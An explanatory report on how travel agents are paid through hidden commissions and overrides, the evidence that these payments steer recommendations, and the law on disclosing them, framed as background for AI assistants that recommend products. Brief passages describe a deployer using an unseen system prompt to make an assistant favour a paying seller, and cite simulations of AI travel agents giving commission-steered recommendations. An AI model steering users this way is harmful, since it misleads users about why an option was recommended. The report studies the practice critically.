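# Undisclosed commissions in travel agencies and in AI assistants that recommend products

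## How are travel agents paid, and what does the customer see?

A travel agent sells flights, hotel rooms, cruises and tours provided by other businesses, called suppliers. In leisure travel, the agent often charges the customer little or nothing and lives on commission, a share of the price that the supplier pays the agent for the sale. US agencies sold $128 billion of travel in 2025, and more than a quarter of travel goes through an agency, according to the *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) from the American Society of Travel Advisors (ASTA), a trade association.

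AI assistants now recommend products too, and some can buy them. The companies behind these assistants can take money from sellers, much as travel agents do. In both cases, a seller pays for the advice a customer receives, possibly without the customer's knowledge. Travel agencies have worked this way for decades, so the payments have established names and a history.

### One cruise booking

Suppose a couple books a $4,000 cruise through an agent, and the cruise line pays a base commission of 15%. A base commission is a set share of the sale price that a supplier pays the agent on each booking. On the full price it would be $600, but it is usually less because most large cruise lines exclude part of the price, called a non-commissionable fare, from the calculation. ASTA's *The History, Economic Impact and Future of Non-Commissionable Fares (NCFs)* (2026) gives the example of a $2,000 booking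 for two people, with $120 of taxes and $100 of other excluded fees per person. If every figure is doubled to match the $4,000 cruise, $880 is excluded and the agent earns 15% of the remaining $3,120, which is $468, an effective rate of 11.7%.

The agent who gave the advice rarely keeps the whole commission. Most US leisure agents are now self-employed and work through a host agency, a larger agency that lends them its accreditation and takes a share of their commissions. Agents keep 80% on average, according to Travel Market Report's *TMR Distribution Outlook 2026*. In this example, the agent would get $374 and the host $94. Splits vary, and some hosts take more. Fora, for example, takes 30%, according to AARP.

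The cruise line may also pay an override, an extra payment to an agency for meeting one supplier's sales or market-share target. In another of ASTA's examples, the host agency receives a 3% override and a consortium, a group of agencies that bargains jointly with suppliers, receives 2%. Both percentages apply to the same reduced base. At those rates, the couple's $4,000 would be divided as follows.

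| Where the money goes | Amount | What the couple see |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and port charges | $480 | Usually a separate line |
| Base commission, agent's share | $374 | Nothing |
| Base commission, host agency's share | $94 | Nothing |
| Override to the host agency | $94 | Nothing |
| Override to the consortium | $62 | Nothing |
| Kept by the cruise line | $2,896 | Nothing separate from the fare |
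| Total | $4,000 | The price |

So $624 of the fare goes to intermediaries, and an ordinary invoice would not show it. The couple might not save anything by booking direct. Cruise lines say they want direct and agency prices to match, and where they do, the line keeps the $624 on a direct booking. That is why the agent's help looks free. Biesiada (2023) noted in *How advisors make money* that agents usually receive most of their pay only once the client travels. That can be months after the couple last looked at the invoice.

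A preferred supplier is one that an agency has agreed to favour, usually in return for better commission. A service fee is a charge the customer pays the agent directly, so it is the one payment the customer is sure to see. Under the merchant model, the agency takes no commission. Instead, it obtains a hotel room at a wholesale price, say $160, and sells it for $200. The agency makes $40, the same as it would from a 20% commission on a $200 room, and the customer sees a price of $200 either way.

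### How airline tickets stopped paying

Airline tickets were once the core of the business. When the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, agencies sold about half of all tickets and earned an average commission of about 8%, according to *Domestic Aviation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Airlines then competed for agents' business by raising commission rates and adding overrides. By 1993 agencies were selling 85% of tickets, and the average domestic commission peaked at 10.05% in 1994. This income let agencies plan trips and issue tickets without charging customers.

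The airlines cut agents' base commissions in steps, according to *The Travel Agency System Today* (National Commission to Ensure Consumer Information and Choice in the Airline Industry, 2002). In February 1995 they capped the commission on a domestic ticket at $50, so an agent on a 10% rate earned nothing extra on the part of a fare above $500. They cut the rate to 8% in September 1997 and to 5% in October 1999. In August 2001 they lowered the cap to $20 for a round trip, and in March 2002 most large carriers stopped paying base commission on domestic tickets. Agents had little power to resist. Delta announced the first cap and lost no agency business. TWA returned to the old rates after settling an antitrust case, but gained no sales and brought back the cap within months.

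Airlines kept paying overrides after the base rate reached zero. The National Commission understood that overrides had even grown, though small agencies outside a consortium were less likely to get them. Every airline had paid roughly the same 10% base commission, whereas an override comes from one airline and depends on selling that airline's seats. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, pointed out in 2002 that no rule required agents to tell customers about preferred-supplier relationships.

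Agencies made up the lost income by charging customers service fees and by selling more of the products that still paid commissions. Fewer than 3% of agents charged service fees before the 1995 cap; in a 1998 survey of ASTA members that GAO cites, 64% did. David Rojahn, who ran a five-person agency in Denver, told the Wharton magazine about its move into family travel, small cruises and food and wine tours. Many other agencies made similar moves. According to *Travel Industry Survey 2025* (West, 2025), cruises made up a third of agencies' gross bookings in 2024, and all-inclusive resorts another 13%.

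A travel agency can be a seller's agent, which acts for the seller, or a buyer's agent, which acts for the customer. Airline officials told GAO in 1999 that travel agencies were agents of the airline. According to Travel Weekly's *More than half of U.S. advisors now charge fees*, ASTA later replaced "Agents" with "Advisors" in its name to convey that its members act for the customer. It also urged members to charge fees, as professional consultants do, though most of their suppliers continued to pay them.

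### Does most agency revenue come from commissions?

US leisure agents very probably earn most of their income from commissions. Biesiada reported that commissions and overrides made up the bulk of revenue in a 2023 trade survey. The clearest breakdown in dollars comes from an older survey by the website Host Agency Reviews, described in TravelAge West's *Survey Examines Travel Advisor Income* (2019). Agents who responded reported average commissions of $41,417, service fees of $5,863, consultation fees of $2,919 and $5,582 from other sources. Commissions were therefore about 74% of the total, and the two kinds of fee about 16%.

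Fees have spread since then. A 2025 study by the World Travel Agents Associations Alliance, reported by Travel Weekly, found that 55% of US agencies charge them. *Are Travel Advisors Paid Fairly?* (Shapiro, 2025) reported a survey of 186 US agents that spring, in which 58% charged fees "sometimes" or "always". TravelAge West reported a figure of 56% for members of two agency networks that autumn. The three figures are similar, but an agency that charges a fee can still depend on its suppliers for income. The Alliance found that the most common arrangement in the US combines a consultation fee with commission.

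A rough calculation suggests that agents earn more from suppliers than from customer fees on a typical booking. The average sale was $4,401 per booking in 2024, and agents earned about 10% of it, or $440, according to Host Agency Reviews' *How Much Do Travel Agents Make?*. In Shapiro's survey, respondents most often reported an average fee of less than $200. An agent who charged the full $200 would still get more than two-thirds of the income from the supplier. None of these surveys drew a random sample. Travel Weekly's *Travel Industry Survey 2025* (2025), much larger than most with 1,562 responses, states that its respondents do not represent all US agencies.

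The claim doesn't hold for corporate travel agencies, which book trips for companies' employees. Their business model is based on transaction fees, as ASTA's research director explained in an older Travel Market Report piece, *Travel Agents Net Their Highest Profits in Years*. In South Africa, more than 90% of such agencies use service-fee structures, according to Travel News' *WTAAA study shows global shift to professional fees* (2025). But hotels still pay corporate agencies commissions on some rates, and airlines pay them incentives on some bookings. One consultant told Rowh, in *Coming to Grips with Commissions*, that most buyers never see these arrangements. These buyers are professional travel managers who have contracts and booking data. Some of them negotiate for the agency to pass the commissions back to their company, and then pay the agency higher management fees.

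New Zealand is also a weaker case for the claim, because airlines there cut commissions by 80% to 100%, and 95% of agencies now charge professional fees.

Whether online agencies are paid mainly by commission depends on what counts as a commission. Expedia's revenue was $14.7 billion in 2025, according to Expedia Group's *Segment Information*. About 70% was merchant revenue, 22% was agency revenue (the ordinary commission model), and 9% came from advertising and media. Airline tickets brought in under 3% of the total, roughly what one would expect after 2002. Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, had a similar split in the last quarter of 2025, with 67% merchant and 28% agency revenue, according to the investment research firm Zacks.

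Those figures may understate the role of commissions in online travel, because companies use the accounting label "merchant" loosely. Booking.com Holding B.V.'s *Annual Report 2025* applies it to any transaction in which the company handles the traveller's payment. A summary of the parent company's accounts by Medici List, a site that digests company filings, lists reservation commissions among the parent's merchant revenues. A hotel that gives up part of the room price to Booking.com may therefore be paying a commission whether or not the revenue is labelled "merchant". It is safer to say that online agencies, like leisure agents, earn most of their money out of the price of what they sell, and that the customer sees only the price.

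### What the customer may not know

A travel agent can hide at least three facts about a commission, and a customer can know one of them without knowing the others.

The customer may not know that the agent earns a commission. Someone who pays no fee might never ask who pays the agent instead. This gap in the customer's knowledge is the easiest to fix, because the agent only has to say that the cruise line pays.

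The customer may know that the agency earns a commission but not how much. The headline rate overstates the amount because part of the price often earns no commission. ASTA estimates that a nominal 10% on a cruise is typically worth between 6.5% and 8.5%. At the same nominal rate, a three-night hotel stay costing $1,050, of which $150 is resort fees, yields 8.6%, and an $800 air ticket with only $300 of commissionable fare yields 3.75%. Overrides make the total harder to state, because an agency may not know until later in the year whether it will reach the target. Even the individual agent may be unsure of the total. The co-founder of one host agency complains in Host Agency Reviews' *Rethinking How the Travel Agent Industry Pays Its People* that some hosts keep overrides without telling their own agents. The writer is selling a rival booking system, so the complaint should be treated with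 some caution, but it is consistent with what the corporate consultants describe.

The customer may also not know that commissions differ between suppliers. If every line offered the same 15% on the $4,000 cruise, the couple would pay the same price whichever line they chose, but the agency's commission would vary. Viking pays commission on virtually everything, including taxes, so the agency would earn $600. Norwegian Cruise Line, for sailings from May 2026, excludes only taxes and fees, so it would pay $528. The line in ASTA's example would pay $468. Saltzman (2026) notes in *ASTA Finds that Non-Commissionable Fares Reduce Advisor Commission Rates* that an $800 fare may earn commission on only $400. A line that excluded half the price of the $4,000 cruise would pay $300. Real headline rates and overrides also differ, so the actual spread could be wider or narrower.

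This last gap matters most for the quality of the advice. If every cruise line paid the same commission rate, the agent would have a reason to sell the couple a cruise, and perhaps a more expensive one, but no reason to prefer one line to another at the same price. Unequal commissions create that reason and make steering possible, which means directing a customer to an option because it pays the adviser more rather than because it suits the customer better. A couple who have heard that "the cruise line pays me" know that the commission exists but cannot tell whether another line would have paid twice as much.

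### The parties behind an AI assistant

When an AI assistant gives the advice, a company receives the payment, not the assistant. The developer is the company that builds and trains the AI model. The deployer is the company that offers the assistant to users and sets its instructions, and it may also be the developer. A sponsor is a seller that pays either of them to have its product shown, recommended or bought. The deployer gives many of its instructions in a system prompt, which is text that the model receives along with the user's question and that the user normally does not see. A deployer could use it to tell the model to favour one cruise line, and the user might see no more sign of the payment than the couple saw on their invoice. The travel case therefore raises the questions of whether such a payment would change what an AI assistant recommends and whether it would mislead users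 who do not know about it.

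## Do commissions change what travel agents recommend?

Commissions very probably do change what travel agents recommend, mainly when the customer leaves the choice to the agent. In the 1990s, many US agencies said they sometimes booked a particular airline to earn an override. It is much less clear how often this left a customer with a worse or more expensive trip. The evidence on online agencies is firmer because researchers can record hotel rankings in bulk. Hotels that pay these agencies more commission rank higher.

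### Equal rates and overrides

In the late 1990s, the standard base commission on a US domestic ticket was 8%. If two airlines each offered a $400 fare on the same route, the agent earned $32 from either. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on Travel Agent Commission Overrides* (1999) concluded that base commissions therefore gave agents no incentive to bias the options they presented. Base commissions still rewarded agents for selling a more expensive ticket, as with the cruises in section 1.

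An override gives agents a reason to favour one airline. Suppose an airline pays an agency 2% of what the agency sells for it in a year, rising to 3% once those sales reach $2,000,000. The Inspector General examined one airline's contract that applied the higher rate to all sales in the period, not only those above the target. On those terms, the agency would earn just under $40,000 if it narrowly missed the target and $60,000 if it reached it.

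| Agency's sales for this airline | Override rate | Override earned |
|---|---|---|
| $1,990,000 | 2% | $39,800 |
| $2,000,000 | 3% | $60,000 |

The last $10,000 of tickets earns the agency $20,200, which is more than the passengers paid for them. The ordinary 2% commission accounts for $200, and the other $20,000 is the extra 1% on everything the agency sold for that airline during the year. At 8%, the base commission on the same tickets would be $800.

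The incentive also changes over the year. In December, an agency just below the target can gain a lot from a few more bookings. An agency far below the target has little reason to try to reach it, and one that has already passed it earns only $300 on the next $10,000. Customers with identical requests could therefore get different advice in March and December.

Commissions can change what an agent recommends only if the money reaches the agent, or at least the agent's manager. An agent has no reason to pursue overrides that the host agency doesn't disclose. But a manager can pressure agents without sharing the money with them. The Inspector General described sales managers who might frequently remind employees to sell a particular airline.

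Airlines also set other kinds of target. According to GAO, an agency typically earned an override when an airline's share of the agency's sales exceeded that airline's share of all agency bookings in the area. Frontier Airlines complained that a competitor in North Dakota set a much higher target, paying overrides only to agents who booked more than 90% of their flights on it. Knowledge at Wharton reported in 2002 that Air Canada tied its bonuses on domestic tickets to sales of its international ones. Agents would have sold many of the domestic tickets anyway because Air Canada dominated that market, but to collect the bonus they also had to favour the airline on routes where it faced competition.

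### An economic model of biased advice

How much commissions shift an agent's advice should depend on what the agent loses by giving bad advice. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models sellers who pay commissions to compete for an adviser's recommendation. One of two products, A and B, suits the customer better, but the customer cannot tell which. The adviser has private information and believes that A is the better match with probability q.

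The adviser earns commission a for selling A and commission b for selling B. The adviser also gains an amount w if the product turns out to be the suitable one. This amount can stand for a fine avoided, future business kept or simple concern for the customer. Recommending A is then worth a + qw to the adviser, and recommending B is worth b + (1 − q)w. The two are equal at this value of q:

cutoff = 1/2 − (a − b) / 2w

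The adviser recommends A when the probability that A suits the customer is above the cutoff. With equal commissions the cutoff is one half, so the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer.

In the cruise example from section 1, Viking would pay the agency $132 more in commission than the line in ASTA's example. The values of w below are invented.

| What a suitable match is worth to the agent (w) | Lowest chance that Viking is the better match at which the agent recommends it |
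|---|---|
| $2,000 | 47% |
| $1,000 | 43% |
| $200 | 17% |
| $132 or less | 0% |

The $132 hardly affects what an agent recommends if they care a lot about suitability, but an agent who cares little recommends Viking to nearly everyone. If the agent values suitability at less than $132, their knowledge of cruises doesn't affect the recommendation.

In the model, commissions affect advice only through the difference between them. According to Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011), two sellers who pay the same commission get equal consideration, whether they pay $1,000 or $10,000. Sellers with the same costs end up paying the same commission because each has the same reason to outbid the other. Advice is then balanced even if the adviser cares little about suitability, although commissions are higher in that case.

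A seller with lower costs than its rivals can afford a higher commission, so the adviser sells more of its product. Inderst and Ottaviani count some of this as a benefit to the economy as a whole, because it is efficient to sell more of the products that cost less to supply. But in their model sellers charge as much as the advised customer is willing to pay, so the gain goes to the sellers and the adviser.

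Sellers pay higher commissions when they can hide them. When a seller openly increases its commission, customers trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product, but a hidden increase doesn't have this effect. Disclosure therefore lowers commissions in the model, but it cuts the lower-cost producer's commission more. This can reduce efficiency if the adviser already cares a lot about whether the product suits the customer, while disclosure improves efficiency if the adviser cares little about this.

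These results assume that customers know the adviser takes commissions, guess their size correctly and discount the advice accordingly. A couple who believe their agent's help is free would put too much weight on the recommendation, so the model probably understates the harm to customers like them.

### What agencies and airlines told investigators

The best figures on agents' behaviour come from Travel Weekly's 1998 survey, for which a polling firm interviewed a stratified random sample of 704 agency locations. In results that the Inspector General cited, 52% of agencies had received overrides in 1997. Of those, 69% (about 36% of all agencies) said they usually or sometimes booked a specific airline to get them. "Usually or sometimes" could describe an agency that did this daily or one that did it twice a year.

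GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (1996) gives a rough idea of how many bookings overrides could influence. GAO interviewed nine of the ten largest US agencies, which together made over a third of all agency ticket sales. Most estimated that customers defer to the agent about 25% of the time, and that overrides then tend to be the "tie-breaker". All nine said other factors mattered more, including low fares, convenient schedules, frequent-flier miles and companies' own contracts with airlines.

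If those estimates were right, overrides decided at most about a quarter of bookings, often between options that were nearly equally good. The agencies had an obvious interest in giving low estimates, and GAO had earlier worried that the true proportion was larger. One agency told GAO that its entire profit in the previous year had come from overrides. It's hard to believe that such an agency considered them only when all else was equal.

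Agencies also had the means to act on the incentive. The reservation systems had to present flights neutrally, but an agency could buy software that rearranged the display. The Inspector General recorded the term "biasing software" in use for some of it. Simple versions cost about $100 plus $75 a month. They could show seats on the preferred airline first, or remind the employee to offer it. An employee could then truthfully tell a caller that a flight was "the only one showing on my screen". One source told the auditors that agents made 85% of sales from the first screen.

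The audit has serious gaps. The Inspector General asked ten major airlines for their override agreements. Four supplied partial information and six supplied nothing. The agencies also refused, citing confidentiality clauses. One airline's contract allowed it to cancel immediately if anyone outside the two companies learned the terms. The auditors recommended that the department find a way to inform consumers about overrides, although they had received no direct evidence that agencies had misled clients. An agency representative explained that such evidence was hard to find because nothing recorded what the passenger had asked for or how the agent had chosen, so little can be concluded from its absence.

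Between 1994 and 1996, the Justice Department subpoenaed airlines for data on override commissions and analysed it statistically. It also had people call selected agencies to see whether agents would steer them to a preferred airline without mentioning a lower fare. The results were inconclusive, and the department closed the case in October 1996. But this was an antitrust inquiry, and according to *Airline Deregulation*, the department could not show that dominant airlines had used overrides to disadvantage smaller ones or keep them out of a market. Overrides could change many passengers' bookings without affecting competition that much.

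### Two tests by telephone

Some small airlines were sure that they were losing passengers because of overrides. Air South, a low-fare airline based in South Carolina, hired a consultant in 1995 to call travel agents anonymously. GAO reported that agents did not at first mention Air South's available flights in 56% of the calls in Miami. Even after the caller asked for the lowest fare, they left out Air South 30% of the time, though the reservation systems listed its flights. They often suggested American Airlines, the largest carrier in Miami. American's chief executive told GAO that encouraging agents to steer traffic to an airline was simply good business practice.

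The test is consistent with an effect of overrides, but Air South commissioned it and had an interest in the result. Some agents may also have left out Air South because it was a small airline they knew little about. To blame overrides with any confidence, one would need to know whether agents who had a deal with American left out Air South more often than agents who had none.

The same difficulty affects a larger test that Consumer Reports Travel Letter published in 2001. Its anonymous callers asked 840 agents for all the lowest-fare options on a route, while consultants checked the answers in real time on two reservation systems. Travel Weekly's *Agents fuming about Consumer Reports study* gives the results:

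- 51% of agents gave all the lowest-fare options when first asked.
- Another 12% did so when the caller asked them to check again.
- 25% gave only some of the options.
- 12% never gave the lowest fare.

Eventually, 88% of the agents offered at least one flight at the lowest fare. People have often quoted the first figure as the share who found that fare, which makes the agents look worse than they were. Agents more often failed by leaving out another airline with the same price. An agent who used override commissions to choose between equal fares would do this, but so would a hurried agent who read out the first line on the screen.

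The magazine acknowledged that it did not know whether the cause was poor training, lack of skill, inadequate technology or bias. When it later asked the 840 agents about overrides, only 20% said they had them, and so many refused to answer that a comparison of agents with and without overrides would have been unreliable. Agents also objected that they put little effort into anonymous callers who might only be shopping around. That would explain some bad answers without any commission being involved, but genuine first-time customers could get the same poor service.

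### Does repeat business keep agents honest?

The trade's main reply is that agents who give bad advice lose customers. Richard Copland, then ASTA's president, made this argument to Travel Weekly in response to the telephone test. He added that agents had been unable to move bookings away from the airlines that cut their commissions. American Express argued that preferred relationships sometimes save the customer money.

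Copland's point about the commission cuts has some force, because if agents could easily redirect passengers, TWA should have gained sales when it restored the old rates, and it did not. But the cap cost an agent only $10 on a $600 ticket, whereas an override can be worth $20,000 on a handful of bookings. The episode is good evidence that many passengers chose their own airline, but weaker evidence about what agents did for passengers with no preference.

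Repeat business is one source of w in the economic model. Suppose a client would book a similar cruise every year for the next five years, earning the agency $468 each time. If the client leaves, the agency loses $2,340 in future commissions. If an unsuitable cruise has a 50% chance of driving the client away, w is $1,170, and the agent recommends the other line over Viking when at least 56% sure that it is the better match. If the chance is 10%, w falls to $234 and the agent has to be 78% sure. At 5%, the expected loss is only $117, less than the extra $132 from Viking, so the agent recommends Viking even when certain that the other line is the better match.

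Repeat business discourages bad advice when customers come back often, can recognise bad advice and would leave because of it. Many holidaymakers can't recognise it. A couple who enjoyed their cruise can't know whether they would have enjoyed another line more. Fares are easier to check, but a passenger whose agent chose between two equally priced airlines has little to complain about. Repeat business should therefore prevent bad mistakes much better than it prevents a steady preference for companies that pay higher commissions.

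In The Christian Science Monitor's *Travel Agents* (1997), critics of overrides thought that frequent flyers were probably safe, because they know their options and usually collect miles with one airline, and that people who fly once or twice a year were the most likely to lose out. Much as the largest agencies had told GAO, an anonymous Boston agent said that when a client names no airline, "that's when we go with our preference", meaning the airline paying the override, though the agency also looked for the lowest fare.

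Airline incentives may influence how travel agencies serve even corporate customers, who should be the hardest to steer because they book constantly and can audit the results. Business Travel News describes a hypothetical case in which a company negotiates a good discount with a new airline, but its travel agency is slow to move bookings over because hurrying would make it miss its volume target with the old airline. The publication notes that such incentives are often a major source of revenue for corporate agencies.

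### Hotel rankings on Booking.com and Expedia

An online travel agency recommends hotels largely by the order in which it lists them. Hotels commonly pay commissions of 15% to 25% of the booking value, according to *The End of Rented Discovery* (2026). A site that wanted to maximise its income from each search would rank hotels by the commission on a booking multiplied by the chance of a booking. Suppose two hotels both charge $200. The first pays 15% and 4% of viewers book it, so the site earns an average of $1.20 per viewer. The second pays 25% and 3% of viewers book it, so the site earns $1.50. The site therefore earns more by listing the second hotel first, although customers prefer the other one. If only 2% of viewers booked the second hotel, the site would earn $1.00 per viewer from it and would list it below the first, so customers' preferences limit the bias but don't remove it.

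In *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2020) studied whether booking sites rank hotels lower when the hotels charge less elsewhere. They collected daily search results from Booking.com and Expedia for 250 cities in 13 countries between July 2016 and January 2017. They also examined signs that a hotel was paying extra commission. The figures here come from the 2018 version of the paper.

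In Booking.com's Preferred Partner programme, hotels paid a higher commission for benefits that included more visibility. Hunold and colleagues compared each hotel with itself over time, which removes fixed differences such as location. Hotels ranked about 75 places higher while they were in the programme, in lists where the average position was 108. A hotel may have made other improvements when it joined, so the exact number is uncertain. But the programme sold visibility, so there is little doubt that joining raised a hotel's position. Expedia likewise told hotels that their commission rate affected their position. Booking.com labelled its default list "Our top picks", and Expedia labelled its default list "Recommended".

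Both sites also ranked a hotel lower when its room was cheaper elsewhere. When the site's price was 10% above the price on the hotel's own website, the hotel dropped by about one place on Booking.com and a little over three on Expedia. A list designed purely to find the customer's best match would ignore the price on another site. The sites may have been punishing hotels for undercutting them, or demoting hotels that customers were likely to book elsewhere. In either case the site's revenue influenced the order, but Hunold and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations because they had only rough measures of how likely a booking was.

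A higher position matters only if it changes what people book. Hotels near the top get more clicks, but good hotels also tend to be near the top, so a simple comparison exaggerates the effect of position. A 2018 study by Ursu, summarised by Hunold and colleagues, avoided this problem by using random variation in Expedia's rankings. It found that people clicked more on higher-placed hotels, but once they had opened a hotel's page, its position didn't affect whether they booked. For a hotel, moving up one place was equivalent to a price cut of between $0.55 and $3.19, well below most earlier estimates.

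*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) also uses Expedia data from searches in which the site ordered hotels at random. These were about 30% of searches, which left 51,510 search sessions for analysis. Researchers can use such data to measure how much a high position is worth, but not to learn why a site awarded it. Together with the commission findings, the data suggest that payment mostly affects which hotels people look at, and that customers still judge for themselves once they have seen the details. A customer who hears only one or two suggestions, from a travel agent on the telephone or from an AI agent, has less chance to do that. In simulations, *TourMart* (2026) found 7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired sessions with AI travel agents.

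## What must a travel agent tell the customer about commissions?

Whether a travel agent must tell a customer about a commission depends mainly on whom the agent acts for. Under English law, an adviser who owes the customer a duty of loyalty may keep a commission only if the customer knows about it and agrees. An agent who acts for the seller doesn't owe the customer that duty, although consumer law may still prohibit misleading the customer. In the late 1990s, US federal officials considered requiring agents to disclose airline overrides, but no such rule followed. The current federal rule covers flight displays and doesn't mention commissions.

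### Secret commissions

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or company director, who has undertaken to act for another person with single-minded loyalty. A fiduciary may not profit from the position without the other person's fully informed consent. If a business secretly pays a commission to someone it knows is the customer's fiduciary, English law treats the payment as a bribe, and the customer can recover the amount from the business.

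Suppose the couple in section 1 had booked their cruise under English law through an agent who was their fiduciary and never mentioned a commission. They could claim the $468 base commission from the cruise line, even if the cruise suited them. If the agent had acted only for the cruise line, they would have no such claim. The agent's status therefore decides most cases, regardless of whether the advice was good.

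It isn't obvious whether a travel agent acts for the seller or the customer. In 1999 the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General classed travel agents as seller's agents because the airlines paid them. In 2004 the department said, in a different context, that travel agents act for travellers as well as airlines. An agent may act for both sides in one booking, by choosing a cruise for the couple and then collecting their money for the cruise line. If agents act for whoever pays them, as the Inspector General assumed, an agent paid only by commission is always the seller's agent. English courts look instead at what the adviser has undertaken to do.

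### The car dealers in Hopcraft

In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the UK Supreme Court decided three cases about people who bought cars on credit. In a typical sale, the customer agrees a price with a dealer, who then obtains an offer of finance from a lender. The lender pays the dealer a commission. These customers had either been told nothing about the commission or had received documents saying that a commission of an unstated amount might be paid. They had all won in the Court of Appeal, but the Supreme Court rejected their claims for bribery and disloyalty because it held that the dealers were not fiduciaries.

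The dealers were trying to sell cars at a profit, and arranging finance was part of the sale. They had never promised to set aside their own interests, and they had no authority to commit a customer to a loan. Customers may well have trusted the dealers to find them a good deal, and the dealers could influence their decisions, but the court did not consider either enough to create a fiduciary relationship. The court also held that bribery requires such a relationship, overruling an earlier decision, so even a contractual promise of impartial advice does not by itself turn a commission into a bribe.

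The court held that fiduciaries must disclose all the material facts, and what that includes depends on the circumstances. A travel agent who was a fiduciary probably could not rely on small print saying that suppliers "may" pay commission. If one cruise line paid the agent twice as much as another, that difference would seem material to a couple choosing between them. Skadden's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Rules on Fiduciaries, Bribery and Disclosure* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, described the standard for becoming a fiduciary as high, but suggested that insurance brokers and other fiduciaries review whether customers know about their commissions and consent to them.

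The features that counted against the car buyers fit some travel agents better than others.

| What mattered to the court | Car dealer | Travel agent paid only by commission | Travel agent who also charges a planning fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the advice a separate service? | No, it is part of selling the car | Usually not, it comes with the booking | Yes, the customer pays for it |
| Is the adviser's own interest in the sale obvious? | Yes | Less so if the help seems free | Less so, because the customer has already paid |
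| Has the adviser promised to put the customer first? | No | Depends on what the agent said | Depends on what the agent said |

An agent who charges a planning fee therefore seems the most likely to be a fiduciary, especially one who advertises as the client's advocate. A customer could also point out that the trade prefers the word "advisor", though a job title alone would prove little. *Hopcraft* does not bind American courts, so for a US agency it is only an example of how a court might reason.

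One of the car buyers, Mr Johnson, still won his case under a consumer credit law that lets courts reopen unfair agreements. The commission equalled 25% of the amount he borrowed and 55% of the interest and fees. His documents described the dealer as offering products from "a select panel of lenders", but did not mention that one lender had a right of first refusal. The court counted his failure to read the documents against him, but he was commercially unsophisticated and the relevant statements were not prominent. The court awarded him the commission plus interest.

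Mr Johnson might not have won on non-disclosure alone. The size of the commission and the false impression about the choice of lenders were major factors in his success. The law he used does not cover an ordinary holiday booking, and the 11.7% commission in the cruise example is much smaller in relation to the price. But an agency gives a similar false impression if it promises to search the whole market while quietly favouring preferred suppliers.

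### Neutral screens for travel agents

US regulators began with the screens on which agents looked up flights. Airlines owned the early computer reservation systems and used them to put competitors' flights at a disadvantage. The Civil Aeronautics Board adopted rules against this in 1984, and the Department of Transportation renewed them with changes in 1992. System owners could choose their own criteria for ranking flights, but they could not favour a flight because of which airline operated it.

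Even so, a system could favour its owners through criteria that looked neutral. The US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) describes Apollo, a system owned by United and several other airlines. Its ranking favoured the connecting flights that large airlines ran through their hubs. A one-stop Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to Burbank could appear well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and arrived later. Alaska estimated that the display would cost it $15 million a year in revenue, and the department tightened the rules.

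The rules did not stop travel agencies from using the biasing software described in section 2, so customers had no assurance that the agent was looking at a neutral list. When the department renewed the rules in 1992, it reasoned that competition for customers would probably deter agencies from giving misleading advice.

### Two proposals to disclose overrides

H.R. 4742, a bill introduced in Congress in October 1998, would have directed the Secretary of Transportation to write a rule on disclosing commissions. A travel agent would have had to tell a prospective customer aloud about all forms of commission from every airline serving the route, including airlines the agent did not recommend. If the rule had also covered rates, customers could have learned which airline paid the agent most. ProPublica's *Aviation Consumer Right To Know Act of 1998* (1998) lists the last major action on the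 bill as 9 October, the day after its introduction, and Congress adjourned without considering it.

The Inspector General suggested a narrower rule in March 1999. Before a customer booked, the agency would have to disclose three things:

- that it might earn override commissions
- that airlines offered it other rewards based on ticket sales
- that it used software designed to bias its screens towards an airline paying overrides.

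The auditors compared travel agents with shops. A manufacturer may pay a shop to stock its brand, but shoppers can see what is on the shelf and go elsewhere if the choice looks poor. A traveller relies on the agent to find the options and can't see what the agent has left out. The auditors considered abolishing overrides, or all airline payments to agents, but judged that this would interfere much more with private business than disclosure, which they expected to produce most of the same benefits.

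That expectation was probably optimistic. The auditors imagined that a customer who learned of an agent's incentive to book a particular airline would check with another agent who had no such deal. But their suggested wording would have required agencies to reveal only that overrides might exist, not which airline paid them. Since about half of all agencies received overrides, a customer who heard this general warning would not have known which recommendation to doubt or which agent to call next. The bill's approach would have told customers more, but an agent would have needed much longer to explain it on the telephone.

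A senior department official agreed with the audit's findings and the recommendation's aim, but worried that a disclosure rule would be hard to enforce. There was no record of how agents chose flights, so inspectors would have had to make test calls or rely on complaints from customers, who could not easily complain about payments they did not know about. Confidentiality clauses also discouraged agencies from volunteering the details.

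GAO had also criticised overrides as harmful to consumers, but the department's review of the reservation-system rules was never likely to lead to disclosure. When the department opened the review in 1997, it said it did not plan to focus on the competitive effects of overrides, despite their potential importance. The audit found that neither of the department's two relevant proceedings included a plan to examine how overrides affected consumers.

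### What the 2004 rule said about agency incentives

The department ended the review in January 2004 and decided to abandon the reservation-system rules. US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and more travellers were booking online. Most of the rules expired that month. The department kept the ban on biased displays until 31 July 2004 because it expected that the systems would otherwise immediately sell favourable positions to airlines.

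The US Department of Transportation discussed agencies' incentives but did not restrict them. The old rules had defined a subscriber to a reservation system as a ticket agent that "holds itself out as a neutral source of information". The department removed those words because so many agencies had incentive deals with airlines that someone might question their neutrality, and it wanted the remaining rules to still cover transactions involving these agencies.

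The department also dropped a proposal to stop airlines from giving agencies software that could bias the agencies' displays. It accepted that some agencies might use such software to sell customers unsuitable flights, but expected the need for repeat business to limit such sales. ASTA argued that an agency would want a biased display only when serving a company that had negotiated fares with the favoured airline. That argument is hard to reconcile with agencies' answers in the 1998 survey about booking airlines to earn overrides.

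The department's trust in competition also conflicted with its reasoning elsewhere in the same document. When it explained why biased reservation systems were harmful, it argued that switching agencies would not protect customers. Customers were unlikely to discover that a better flight existed or to know why the agent had not booked it, and they might assume it was full. The same applies when an agency biases its own screen. An agency can refuse biasing software, whereas it can't easily correct a biased system, but being able to refuse the software doesn't protect customers from an agency that wants it.

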